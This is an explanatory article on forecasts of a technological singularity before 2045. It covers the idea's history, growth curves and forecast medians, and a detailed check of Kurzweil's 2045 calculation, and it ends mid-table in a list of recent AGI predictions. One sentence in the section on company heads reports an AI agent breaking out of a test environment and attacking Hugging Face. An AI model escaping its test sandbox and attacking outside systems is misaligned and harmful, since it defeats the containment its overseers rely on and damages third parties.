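# Forecasts of a technological singularity before 2045: the reasons given and the record so far

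## What a technological singularity is supposed to be

A technological singularity is a supposed future point after which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee. The best-known date for it is 2045, which the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil popularized, mainly through his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Many company heads, forecasters and popular articles now name an earlier year, citing growing data, heavy investment and recent breakthroughs in artificial intelligence (AI). Others expect the event much later, or never. The dates are hard to compare, partly because they often refer to different events, and partly because a year given alone can stand for quite different claims about probability.

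### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function has no finite, well-defined value, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where density would become infinite. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human affairs in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend and colleague. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was summarising the conversation, so it is unclear which of them chose the word, and his summary does not mention thinking machines.

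The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find it in the work of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea of a singularity and proposed a mechanism for it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent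 machines to design all later machines, so he thought the first would be the last invention people needed to make.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity* why each machine could design a better one. Suppose humans build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something better than the best machine humans can design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on. Chalmers says the argument assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence, that it can be compared between systems, and that each machine does what it is capable of doing. The argument doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes, and any date for a singularity depends on both.

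Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its present meaning. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. Ten years later he presented the influential version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. It described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, because without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He thought its arrival would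 make the old models fail, leaving people as unable to predict what came next as an animal is to predict what humans will do. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Kurzweil emphasized the third of Vinge's routes. According to Fisher and Severini, he sees the singularity of the mid-2040s as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, and as one stage in a growth of order that began just after the Big Bang and will end with intelligence spreading through the universe. He derives the timing from his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next.

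### Three events that share the word

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) summed up several years of work at a think tank called the Sapience Project. He found acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of a mid-century singularity. But the accounts differ on what accelerates. Good says it is intelligence, Kurzweil says it is computations per second per dollar, and some others say it is economic output. They also differ on how long the discontinuity lasts, from a few hours to decades.

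For the purpose of reading dates, it helps to separate three events.

- **AI that matches humans.** The usual name is now artificial general intelligence, or AGI: a system that equals human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Older authors write "human-level AI". The threshold moves from author to author. Chalmers sets it at the average human and keeps a separate label, AI+, for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
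- **AI that improves itself into superintelligence.** This is Good's explosion, and Chalmers regards it as the core sense of "singularity". He puts the end point at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.
- **A vast enlargement of human intelligence.** This is Kurzweil's event. Here people, or their descendants, become the superintelligence by merging with their technology.

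Kurzweil gives separate dates for human-level AI and the singularity. Chalmers reports that Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030, about fifteen years before the 2045 singularity. A company head's forecast of AGI by 2030 is therefore close to Kurzweil's own date for human-level AI, and a headline is wrong to report it as the singularity "coming fifteen years early".

How long superintelligence would take to follow AGI is just as uncertain. Chalmers allowed centuries for the arrival of human-level AI and decades for each step after it, though he thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the later steps. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, roughly 2046 to 2056, but argued that runaway improvement was improbable because people might have to program most of the improvement themselves, slowly. Many other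 AI researchers seem to have shared some of that doubt. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. That survey predates the current generation of AI systems, so it is a poor guide to what researchers believe today, but it shows that a person can expect AGI without expecting an intelligence explosion straight afterwards.

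Nor does the enlargement of human minds have to wait for AGI. Vinge thought that amplifying people was probably a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than building it from nothing, since in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already, in 1993, probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. On that view the third event could come first. (It also shows how slippery the threshold is: few people would call a scientist at a workstation a singularity.)

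### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Most arguments for a date project a curve forward, and the shape of the curve matters more than how steep it looks today.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and a little over a million after twenty, but it never becomes infinite. No year on the curve is special, because any stretch looks like any other when enlarged. To get a date from an exponential trend, a forecaster must therefore take a threshold from some other source, such as an estimate of how much computing equals a human brain, and the date is only as reliable as that threshold. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years.

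In hyperbolic growth the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Chalmers takes the standard example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Say that computing speed doubles with every two years of engineers' work, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the next six months, the next three. The waiting times add up as

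2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4,

and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The formula 4/(4 − t), with t in years, traces this path: it gives 1 at the start, 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half, and no value at all at t = 4. This would be a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Chalmers adds at once that physics forbids it, since even finite energy puts a stop to endless doubling. What survives is the weaker claim that speed and intelligence might run up to physical limits far above the human level. Walsh notes that many advocates claim only exponential growth in any case, so that their singularity is not a mathematical one.

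Logistic growth, the S-curve, begins like exponential growth and then levels off at a ceiling. The table compares the three. The logistic column starts out doubling every year and has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential (doubles yearly) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long) | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7.9 |
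| 3.5 | 11.3 | 8 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 16 | no finite value | 15.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | – | 506 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | – | 999 |

Up to year 4, the exponential and logistic columns differ by less than 2%, too small a difference for any realistic measurement of ability to detect. The hyperbolic column is the slowest of the three until shortly before it goes to infinity.

Growth can also look hyperbolic for decades and still level off. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 fitted a hyperbola to population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over as the old one flattens, so the whole series keeps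 growing exponentially.

Good's mechanism does not determine which curve applies. Walsh shows this with the same arithmetic as the four-year explosion, but he halves the gains instead of the waiting times. If every machine designs a better one but each gain is half the size of the last (½, then ¼, then ⅛), intelligence never exceeds twice its starting level, even after infinitely many generations. It levels off even though each machine builds a better successor, just as in the explosion.

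Whether intelligence appears to "take off" also depends on how it is measured. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) plots the strength of chess programs over more than thirty years and finds a nearly straight line in Elo points, the standard rating, while the computing power behind the programs grew exponentially. The post treats this as evidence that exponential inputs can produce merely linear progress. Growth in computing power is clearly not the same as growth in ability, but progress in chess looks linear only because it is measured in Elo points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and a lead of 200 points means odds of about 3.2 to 1. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs improved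 exponentially.

### How to read a forecast date

Forecasters usually state a median, the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. The median need not be the single most likely year. If a forecaster's median is 2045 and that year passes without the event, that alone does not show poor judgment, because this will happen about half the time even to a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

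Some older predictions imply a median date. Good wrote, in a passage that Vinge quotes, that an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century was "more probable than not", which puts his median at 2000 or earlier. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but that he gave it better than even odds before 2100, so his median must lie between about 2040 and 2100. Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030 doesn't give a median, because he never said how surprised he would be by a date outside it.

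A group's median is the answer of its middle member. If five people say 2030, 2035, 2050, 2090 and never, the median is 2050, and it would still be 2050 if the 2030 answer were 2027 or the 2090 answer were never. This keeps extreme answers from distorting the median, but it also hides them, so it helps to report a second percentile. In the 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100, so a good deal of the probability lay far beyond the 40-year mark. The answers also varied somewhat with the wording of the question.

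Conditional medians cause the most confusion. In some surveys, forecasters estimate when the event will happen on the assumption that it happens before 2100. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 60% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2050. Her conditional median is 2050, but her actual probability that the event happens by then is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Her ordinary median is the year by which that probability reaches 50%, which may be decades later. If she gave the event only a 40% chance of happening before 2100, she would have no ordinary median this century, though her conditional median could still be 2050.

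Chalmers's argument is also conditional. He concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will to build it, or active prevention. A date based on his argument therefore assumes no nuclear war and no effective ban on the research, and a forecast for the actual world must use a lower probability to allow for those possibilities.

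## Kurzweil's argument for 2045

Kurzweil derives 2045 mainly from the trend in the price-performance of computing, meaning how many calculations per second (cps) a fixed sum of money buys. He projects the trend forward, compares it with an estimate of what the human brain does, and picks the year when machines would be so far ahead that human life must, in his view, change profoundly. He makes a separate argument for the software and predicts human-level AI by 2029. The arithmetic behind 2045 is correct, but its last step implies that computing doubles about every six months, at a time when Kurzweil said it was doubling every year.

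### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presents the law as a claim about evolution in general, both biological and technological. The methods produced at one stage help create the next, so each stage comes faster than the last, and the "returns" of the process, such as speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into a process as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself rises. He uses the term "paradigms" for the successive technologies whose S-curves keep the growth going.

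Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The line bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so growth was faster than exponential. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines went through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over. Critics such as Theodore Modis reply that real growth processes level off.

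His appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the law into equations. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

The solution is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets the resources that people devote to computing, N, grow exponentially too:

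dW/dt = c₂NV, with N = c₃e^(c₄t).

Now the logarithm of W grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The doubling time keeps shrinking, as in hyperbolic growth, but W stays finite at every date. Kurzweil also considers equations in which W becomes infinite at a finite date, such as dW/dt = W², but sets them aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

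The model assumes that improvements do not become harder to find. If each doubling of computing power took more knowledge than the one before, V would grow more slowly than W and the acceleration could disappear. Kurzweil thinks the assumption is conservative, because separate innovations in circuits, processors and algorithms multiply one another's effects. His evidence is the historical curve, so his argument is weaker if the curve has stopped bending upwards.

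### From computing power to a date

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation from pages 113 to 120 of the book. The calculation has three steps.

1. **Human brains.** Kurzweil allows 10¹⁶ cps for one brain, enough in his view to reproduce what every brain region does without copying each neuron in detail. Ten billion people then make 10²⁶ cps.
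2. **The early 2030s.** By then $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ cps, and the world spends $10¹² (a trillion dollars) a year on computing. That is 10⁹ lots of $1,000, so each year adds 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps, as much as all living human brains.
3. **The mid-2040s.** By then $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps. With the same spending, each year adds 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil sets the Singularity at 2045 because he expects machine intelligence to be a billion times human capacity by then, which he thinks would expand our intelligence profoundly. He expects machines to match human capacity in the early 2030s, but does not think that would be enough.

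These figures match the book, although the book's own estimates vary. Kurzweil gives a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ cps a year for the early 2030s. For the upper end, he assumes that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet raise the computing power $1,000 can buy to 10²⁰ cps. He puts annual spending on computing in 2005 at about $100 billion in the chapter but about $1 trillion in the appendix. A tenfold error in spending shifts the date by only a little over three years if computing doubles annually.

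The growth rate matters much more. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 in about 14 years means multiplying by 4.4 every year. In a Q&A page for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that information technologies double about every year, which he calculates as a billionfold gain in thirty years. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared the mainframe he had shared as a student with a mobile phone, found a billionfold gain per dollar, and expected the next billionfold gain to take 25 years. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. The table applies each rate to the chapter's own starting point, which the chapter places in 2031.

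| Yearly growth | Basis for the rate | Time for a billionfold gain | Year when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 times | What the 2045 calculation requires | 14 years | 2045 |
| 2.3 times | Kurzweil's 2009 interview | 25 years | 2056 |
| 2 times | Doubling every year | 30 years | 2061 |
| 1.7 times | Doubling every sixteen months | 40 years | 2071 |
| 1.4 times | Doubling about every two years, as in Moore's law | 62 years | 2093 |

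A charitable reading removes much of the gap. If Kurzweil had the specialised chips in mind, the climb starts at 10²⁰ cps, and a millionfold gain in 14 years takes a factor of 2.7 a year. That is close to his own formula. In the appendix he fits the twentieth-century data with

log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

which has growth speeding up from 2.3 times a year in 2031 to 2.7 times in 2045. By this formula $1,000 would buy about 6 × 10¹⁸ cps in 2031, far more than the chapter's 10¹⁷, so the implausible 4.4 comes largely from a cautious starting figure. The formula doesn't quite deliver 2045, however. It falls short of 10²⁶ by a factor of about 40 in that year, and the appendix accordingly gives "around the year 2049". Four years is a small discrepancy for a forecast made four decades ahead. What the forecast really depends on is whether computing has followed the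 double exponential.

### Price-performance since 2005

Growth in computing capacity apparently did accelerate up to about the time Kurzweil wrote. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) cites an estimate by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López of the world's total machine computing capacity. It rose 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007, by which time it was doubling every year. The essay finds that if this acceleration continued, the capacity produced each year would reach 10³⁵ cps by the mid-2040s. But the data end in 2007, and they measure total capacity, which grows with spending as well as with falling prices.

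Kurzweil's own series records the best price-performance of computing achieved from 1939 to 2023. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after adjustment for inflation. That gain is large but well below what he had projected. Doubling every year for 18 years would have given a factor of about 260,000, and the formula in his appendix gives about 220,000.

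Computing power per dollar is also below Kurzweil's forecast. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, his 2023 figure is two orders of magnitude below the 10¹⁶ cps per $1,000 he had expected for that year. This fits his remark, quoted by the trade site NAB Amplify, that a Google machine does 130 billion calculations per second. The quotation omits the unit, but he must mean per dollar, since a whole AI chip is more than a thousand times faster. At that rate, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps, about 80 times less than the formula gives for 2023. Slower growth since 2005 accounts for a factor of roughly 20, and the remaining factor of 4 is how far the best machines were already below the curve in 2005.

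So exponential growth continued, but the doubling time did not shrink as the formula predicted. It should have fallen from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023, but Kurzweil's own average for the period is 16 months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001. The comparison also favours him, because the last machine in his series is Google's TPU v5e, a chip designed specifically for AI, and in 2005 he expected specialised chips and idle machines to bring 10¹⁶ cps for $1,000 forward to around 2020.

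In the same remarks, Kurzweil also mentioned a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second, nearly four times the Google figure. On the same per-dollar reading, this narrows the gap for 2024 to a factor of about 45. But record machines arrive in jumps, so one chip is weak evidence about the trend. Kurzweil's curve passes 10¹⁷ cps per $1,000 in 2026. Extending his sixteen-month doubling from either chip gives between 6 × 10¹⁴ and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for that year, which would put computing about 80 to 180 times behind the curve.

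The length of the delay depends on the milestone. If price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months from its 2023 level, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ cps in about 2036, and the year when new computers match all human brains would come only about five years late. But $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ cps until about 2076, or until the early 2100s if price-performance grew 1.4-fold a year. Reaching 10²⁶ cps by 2045 would require 3.5-fold growth every year from 2023.

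*Halfway to the Singularity* is even more pessimistic. It puts the maximum for 2045 at 10¹⁹ cps per $1,000, and calls 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ much more likely. Doubling every sixteen months would produce the upper figure. The lower range seems too low, because growth would have to slow to between 10% and 22% a year, and the Nvidia chip is already within one doubling of 10¹⁵. Even at 10¹⁹, spending a trillion dollars a year would add a hundred times the capacity of all human brains annually, by Kurzweil's reckoning.

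### Why a billion?

AI Impacts raises a more basic objection, which would apply even if computing had grown as Kurzweil predicted. It sees no reason why the transformation should wait until the computing capacity produced each year is a billion times human capacity. Producing the equivalent of every living human brain each year, as Kurzweil expected for the early 2030s, would presumably be disruptive already. *Halfway to the Singularity* likewise finds no explanation for choosing a billion over a million or a trillion.

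The best reply starts from AI Impacts' own suggestion that the number might make sense as an upper bound, since a large margin allows for errors. If the brain's computing depends on the detailed behaviour of each connection, Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity rises to 10¹⁹ cps, but machines would still be a million times ahead. And if computing grew as fast as the chapter's figures imply, the exact threshold would hardly affect the date, because a further factor of a thousand would take less than five years. A threshold of a million would give about 2040, and a trillion about 2050.

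This defence works only if growth is very fast. With doubling every sixteen months, each factor of a thousand takes 13 years, so the choice between a million and a trillion moves the date by more than 25 years. The defence also treats 2045 as an upper bound, a year by which something disruptive should have happened, whereas Kurzweil presents it as the year when it happens.

AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil calculates the computing power produced in a year, although his comparison calls for the total for all machines in existence. The difference has little effect on his forecast. AI Impacts concedes that the two numbers are probably similar if hardware lasts only a few years, and *Halfway to the Singularity* adds that fast growth makes the latest year's production dominate the total. If production grows by a factor g every year and no machine ever wears out, the total stock is g/(g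 − 1) times the latest year's production. That is twice the production if g is 2, which would make the date one year earlier, and three and a half times if g is 1.4, which would make it just under four years earlier. The mistake, if it is one, therefore makes Kurzweil's date slightly too late.

Kurzweil also argues that a given amount of computing achieves more in a machine than in a brain, since machines share skills instantly, remember accurately and always run at full capacity. AI Impacts points out that having some advantages doesn't show that machines are better overall. The claim matters a great deal at his early-2030s milestone, when machines and brains only match in calculations per second, but he hardly needs it for 2045, when he expects machines to have a billionfold margin.

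### Brain scanning and the date of 2029

Computing capacity does not produce intelligence without software, as Kurzweil acknowledges. He calls it "necessary but not sufficient" and says the organisation and content of the computing matter even more. He expected both to come mainly from reverse-engineering the human brain.

Kurzweil argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that working models followed soon after the data. By 2005, researchers had simulated about two dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He expected that billions of robots the size of blood cells would later scan the brain from inside its capillaries, and that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s. The aim was to learn the brain's methods and add them to those already used in AI, which would not require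 copying a particular person's brain connection by connection.

He also argued that the task was manageable. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million, and only about half of that describes the brain. For instance, the genome specifies the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and growth repeats it billions of times. So the brain's initial design must be fairly compact, however complicated an adult brain becomes through experience. The argument is reasonable about the design's size, but we can't tell from that how long it would take to work out what the design does.

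Kurzweil first gave the date of 2029 before these figures, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), as the year by which a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. By 2002 he had a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under detailed rules. In 2005 he supported the date by estimating that hardware to match a brain would cost about $1,000 by around 2020 and that the software would take about a decade longer, which gave human-level AI by the end of the 2020s.

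The second estimate is the weak one. Kurzweil measured the growth of scanning resolution and of databases, and inferred that understanding would grow at a similar pace. The neuroscientist David Linden replied that data about the brain may grow exponentially while insight grows only linearly, and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen also disputed the pace. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil shows software developing "fast" in some sense but never measures its progress in years, so his argument can't establish that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

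AI has advanced since 2005 mostly through methods other than modeling the brain. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil himself credits algorithmic innovation and big data for the breakthroughs of recent years. His leading examples are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Their artificial neural networks are loosely based on neuroscience but were not derived from brain scans. Human-level AI could still arrive by 2029 this way, but that would do little to support the 2005 argument, which relied on models of the brain.

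If the 2029 date held, it would support the 2045 date. In the questions and answers, Kurzweil says that machine intelligence will gain access to its own design and improve itself in an ever faster cycle, and that the Singularity comes when unenhanced people can no longer follow. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion. But his calculation of 2045 does not include this cycle. It uses only prices, spending and brain capacity. A defender of growth of 3.5 or 4.4 times a year could argue that AI systems would speed up chip design from 2029 onwards. That would be a different argument from an extrapolation of twentieth-century trends, and it would need evidence about what AI systems contribute to research.

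### What *The Singularity is Nearer* changes

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel keeps both dates and the law of accelerating returns, which he now states more narrowly, as a claim about information technologies. He still considers the price-performance of computing the most important trend and writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". If he means computing, this conflicts with his own figures, since he reports an 11,200-fold gain and yearly doubling would have produced a 260,000-fold gain. He may instead mean AI's abilities, because he also lists successes at Go, bar exams and medical diagnosis that he says came sooner than even experts expected.

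Kurzweil has lowered his forecast of how much human minds will gain by 2045. In an older statement, quoted in the article *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he says that by merging with AI in 2045 humans will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold". In 2024 he says that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by that year. He also said in 2005 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, but that figure compares a year's production of computers with all of humanity, so it can't be compared directly with the forecasts for individual minds.

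He has also dropped the most testable part of the forecast, the figure of 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 in the mid-2040s. *Halfway to the Singularity* observes that the sequel still focuses on price-performance but avoids quantified predictions of it. The sequel instead describes the merger more concretely. During the 2030s, technology would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud, and AI would become an extension of the person using it. *Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that an interface between brain and computer would need millions of channels, possibly tens of millions, to do this. Cheaper computing might help engineers design one, but they would also need advances in nanotechnology and medicine, and the price-performance curve does not predict when those might come.

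## Forecasts of an earlier date, and how they are made

Most people who expect a singularity before 2045 base their forecasts on what companies can do now with many billions of dollars, and on what AI might soon contribute to its own development. Kurzweil instead bases his date of 2045 on when $1,000 will buy a certain amount of computing. Most of the earlier dates, though, are for AGI, which Kurzweil expects by 2029.

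### The case for an earlier date

The case for an earlier date starts with computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them) grows four- to fivefold a year. Dilmegani cites this estimate in *AGI/Singularity*, a compilation of forecasts that the research company AIMultiple last updated in November 2026. On Kurzweil's figures, the price-performance of computing grows only about 1.7-fold a year. Over five years, these rates would multiply training compute by 1,000 to 3,000 and price-performance by about 14. Investors pay for most of the difference, so the shortfall in price-performance against Kurzweil's 2005 projection hardly affects this argument. In 2024 Epoch AI also examined whether shortages of power, chips or data would stop the growth in training compute, and concluded that a training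 run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, given enough investment.

Better algorithms multiply the effect of that computing. *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, a page by the Italian translation company Translated, cites an OpenAI figure that the computation needed to train a model fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If that rate still held, a four- to fivefold annual rise in training compute would have the effect of a seven- to ninefold rise. AI progress also depends on data, and people and businesses produce more of it every year. Dilmegani thinks synthetic data, which AI systems generate, can also be safe to use if it is carefully selected.

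The last part of the case is about how AGI could lead to a singularity. If AI systems can do AI research, progress no longer depends on the number of human researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates what would happen after an AI company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give it 900 times as much research thinking. The model assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. As a purely illustrative example, if the new researchers made software improve ten times as fast while computing power grew at its old pace, overall progress would run at 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times its old speed. The paper states that its results depend significantly on guesswork and subjective judgement.

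Forecasters look for early signs of this in the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon doubles every four to four and a half months.

Even so, superintelligence could follow AGI slowly. Dilmegani cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom from 2012 and 2013, in which AI experts gave superintelligence a 75% chance of arriving within thirty years of AGI. By that estimate, if AGI arrived in 2029, a singularity before 2045 would be quite possible but far from certain. People who find the feedback argument convincing have some reason to expect superintelligence to follow sooner.

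### What the forecasters have said

Some company heads now say the singularity has begun. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has been saying much the same since January. Fortune (2026) reports that he once made the claim in reply to a post about recent AI advances, including an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

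They can hardly mean a singularity in Good's sense. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus uses Good's definition and ten tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, all of which an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current systems can do two at most. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the industry, but Altman's other statements support him. Altman told *Time* in 2026 that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI, and an intelligence explosion can't have started without machines that at least match human researchers. He seems to use "singularity" for a period of rapid change that leads up to such machines. In 2025 he had already said that the world was past the "event horizon". The journalist Kahn (2025) thought he might be right and cited an experimental system that rewrites its own code.

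Forecasts for particular years are easier to compare. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put his forecast in writing. Lockwood, who collects such statements on his website, traces the phrase "as early as 2026" to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same timeframe in an essay from January 2025. Dilmegani's list has the later statements by Amodei and by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It also has one by Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, but gives no source for it. Musk's date of 2026 comes from a 2024 Reuters report, though its headline gave the date as "next year". The computer scientist Ben Goertzel gave his forecast in a presentation, which The NESS (2024), a sceptics' society, reported in March of that year.

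| Forecaster | Event | Date | First-hand statement | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2026 | Remarks in a 2024 Reuters report | – |
| Musk | The singularity | Already begun | Posts on X, 2026 | AI is "already superhuman at many things" |
| Altman | AGI inside OpenAI, meaning a system better than humans at most economically valuable work | End of 2026 | *Time* interview, 2026 | OpenAI's research chief puts it 80% of the way there |
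| Altman | The singularity | Already begun | *Relentless* podcast, July 2026 | – |
| Amodei | AGI | About 2027, possibly sooner | World Economic Forum, January 2026 | AI is automating coding and AI research |
| Son | AGI | 2027 or 2028 | February 2025 | – |
| Hassabis | AGI that matches the cognitive abilities of the brain | 2028 or 2029 | *Wall Street Journal* interview, October 2026 | Fast progress in coding and mathematics, as he said in January |
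| Goertzel | Superintelligent AGI | 2027 to 2032 | Presentation, reported March 2024 | – |

Goertzel is the only person in the table who gives a future date for superintelligence far beyond AGI. (He dates human-level AGI separately, and expects it by about 2028 according to McCreary's *AGI Predicted Dates*.) The others give dates for AGI or a machine somewhat above it, or say that the singularity is already here. So many forecasts in the table roughly agree with Kurzweil about human-level AI, but only one clearly contradicts him about the singularity.

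Most of these forecasters also don't say how confident they are, but Hassabis does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, because science and creative reasoning remained harder for AI than coding. His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance that by 2028 there would be "minimal AGI", an agent that reliably does what an average person can do mentally.

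Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott of the platform AI Frontiers offer an estimate that outsiders can check more easily. Dilmegani reports that they give AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and an 80% chance by 2030, using a definition that scores ten mental abilities. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, and at that pace a model would gain the remaining 43 points in another three and a half years, by early 2029. But the remaining points may be the hardest to gain. Khoja and Hiscott say that current systems can't store what they learn from one session to the next, and that fixing this will take at least one breakthrough.

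### The slower medians

Groups of forecasters mostly give later dates than company heads. The table shows some of the groups' medians, as reported by Dilmegani and in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND study, and its researchers then checked and revised it. Metaculus and Manifold are public forecasting sites, and Samotsvety is a small team with a strong record on other questions.

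| Group | Event | Median | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 1,800 forecasters | First "weakly general" AI | 2028 | August 2026 |
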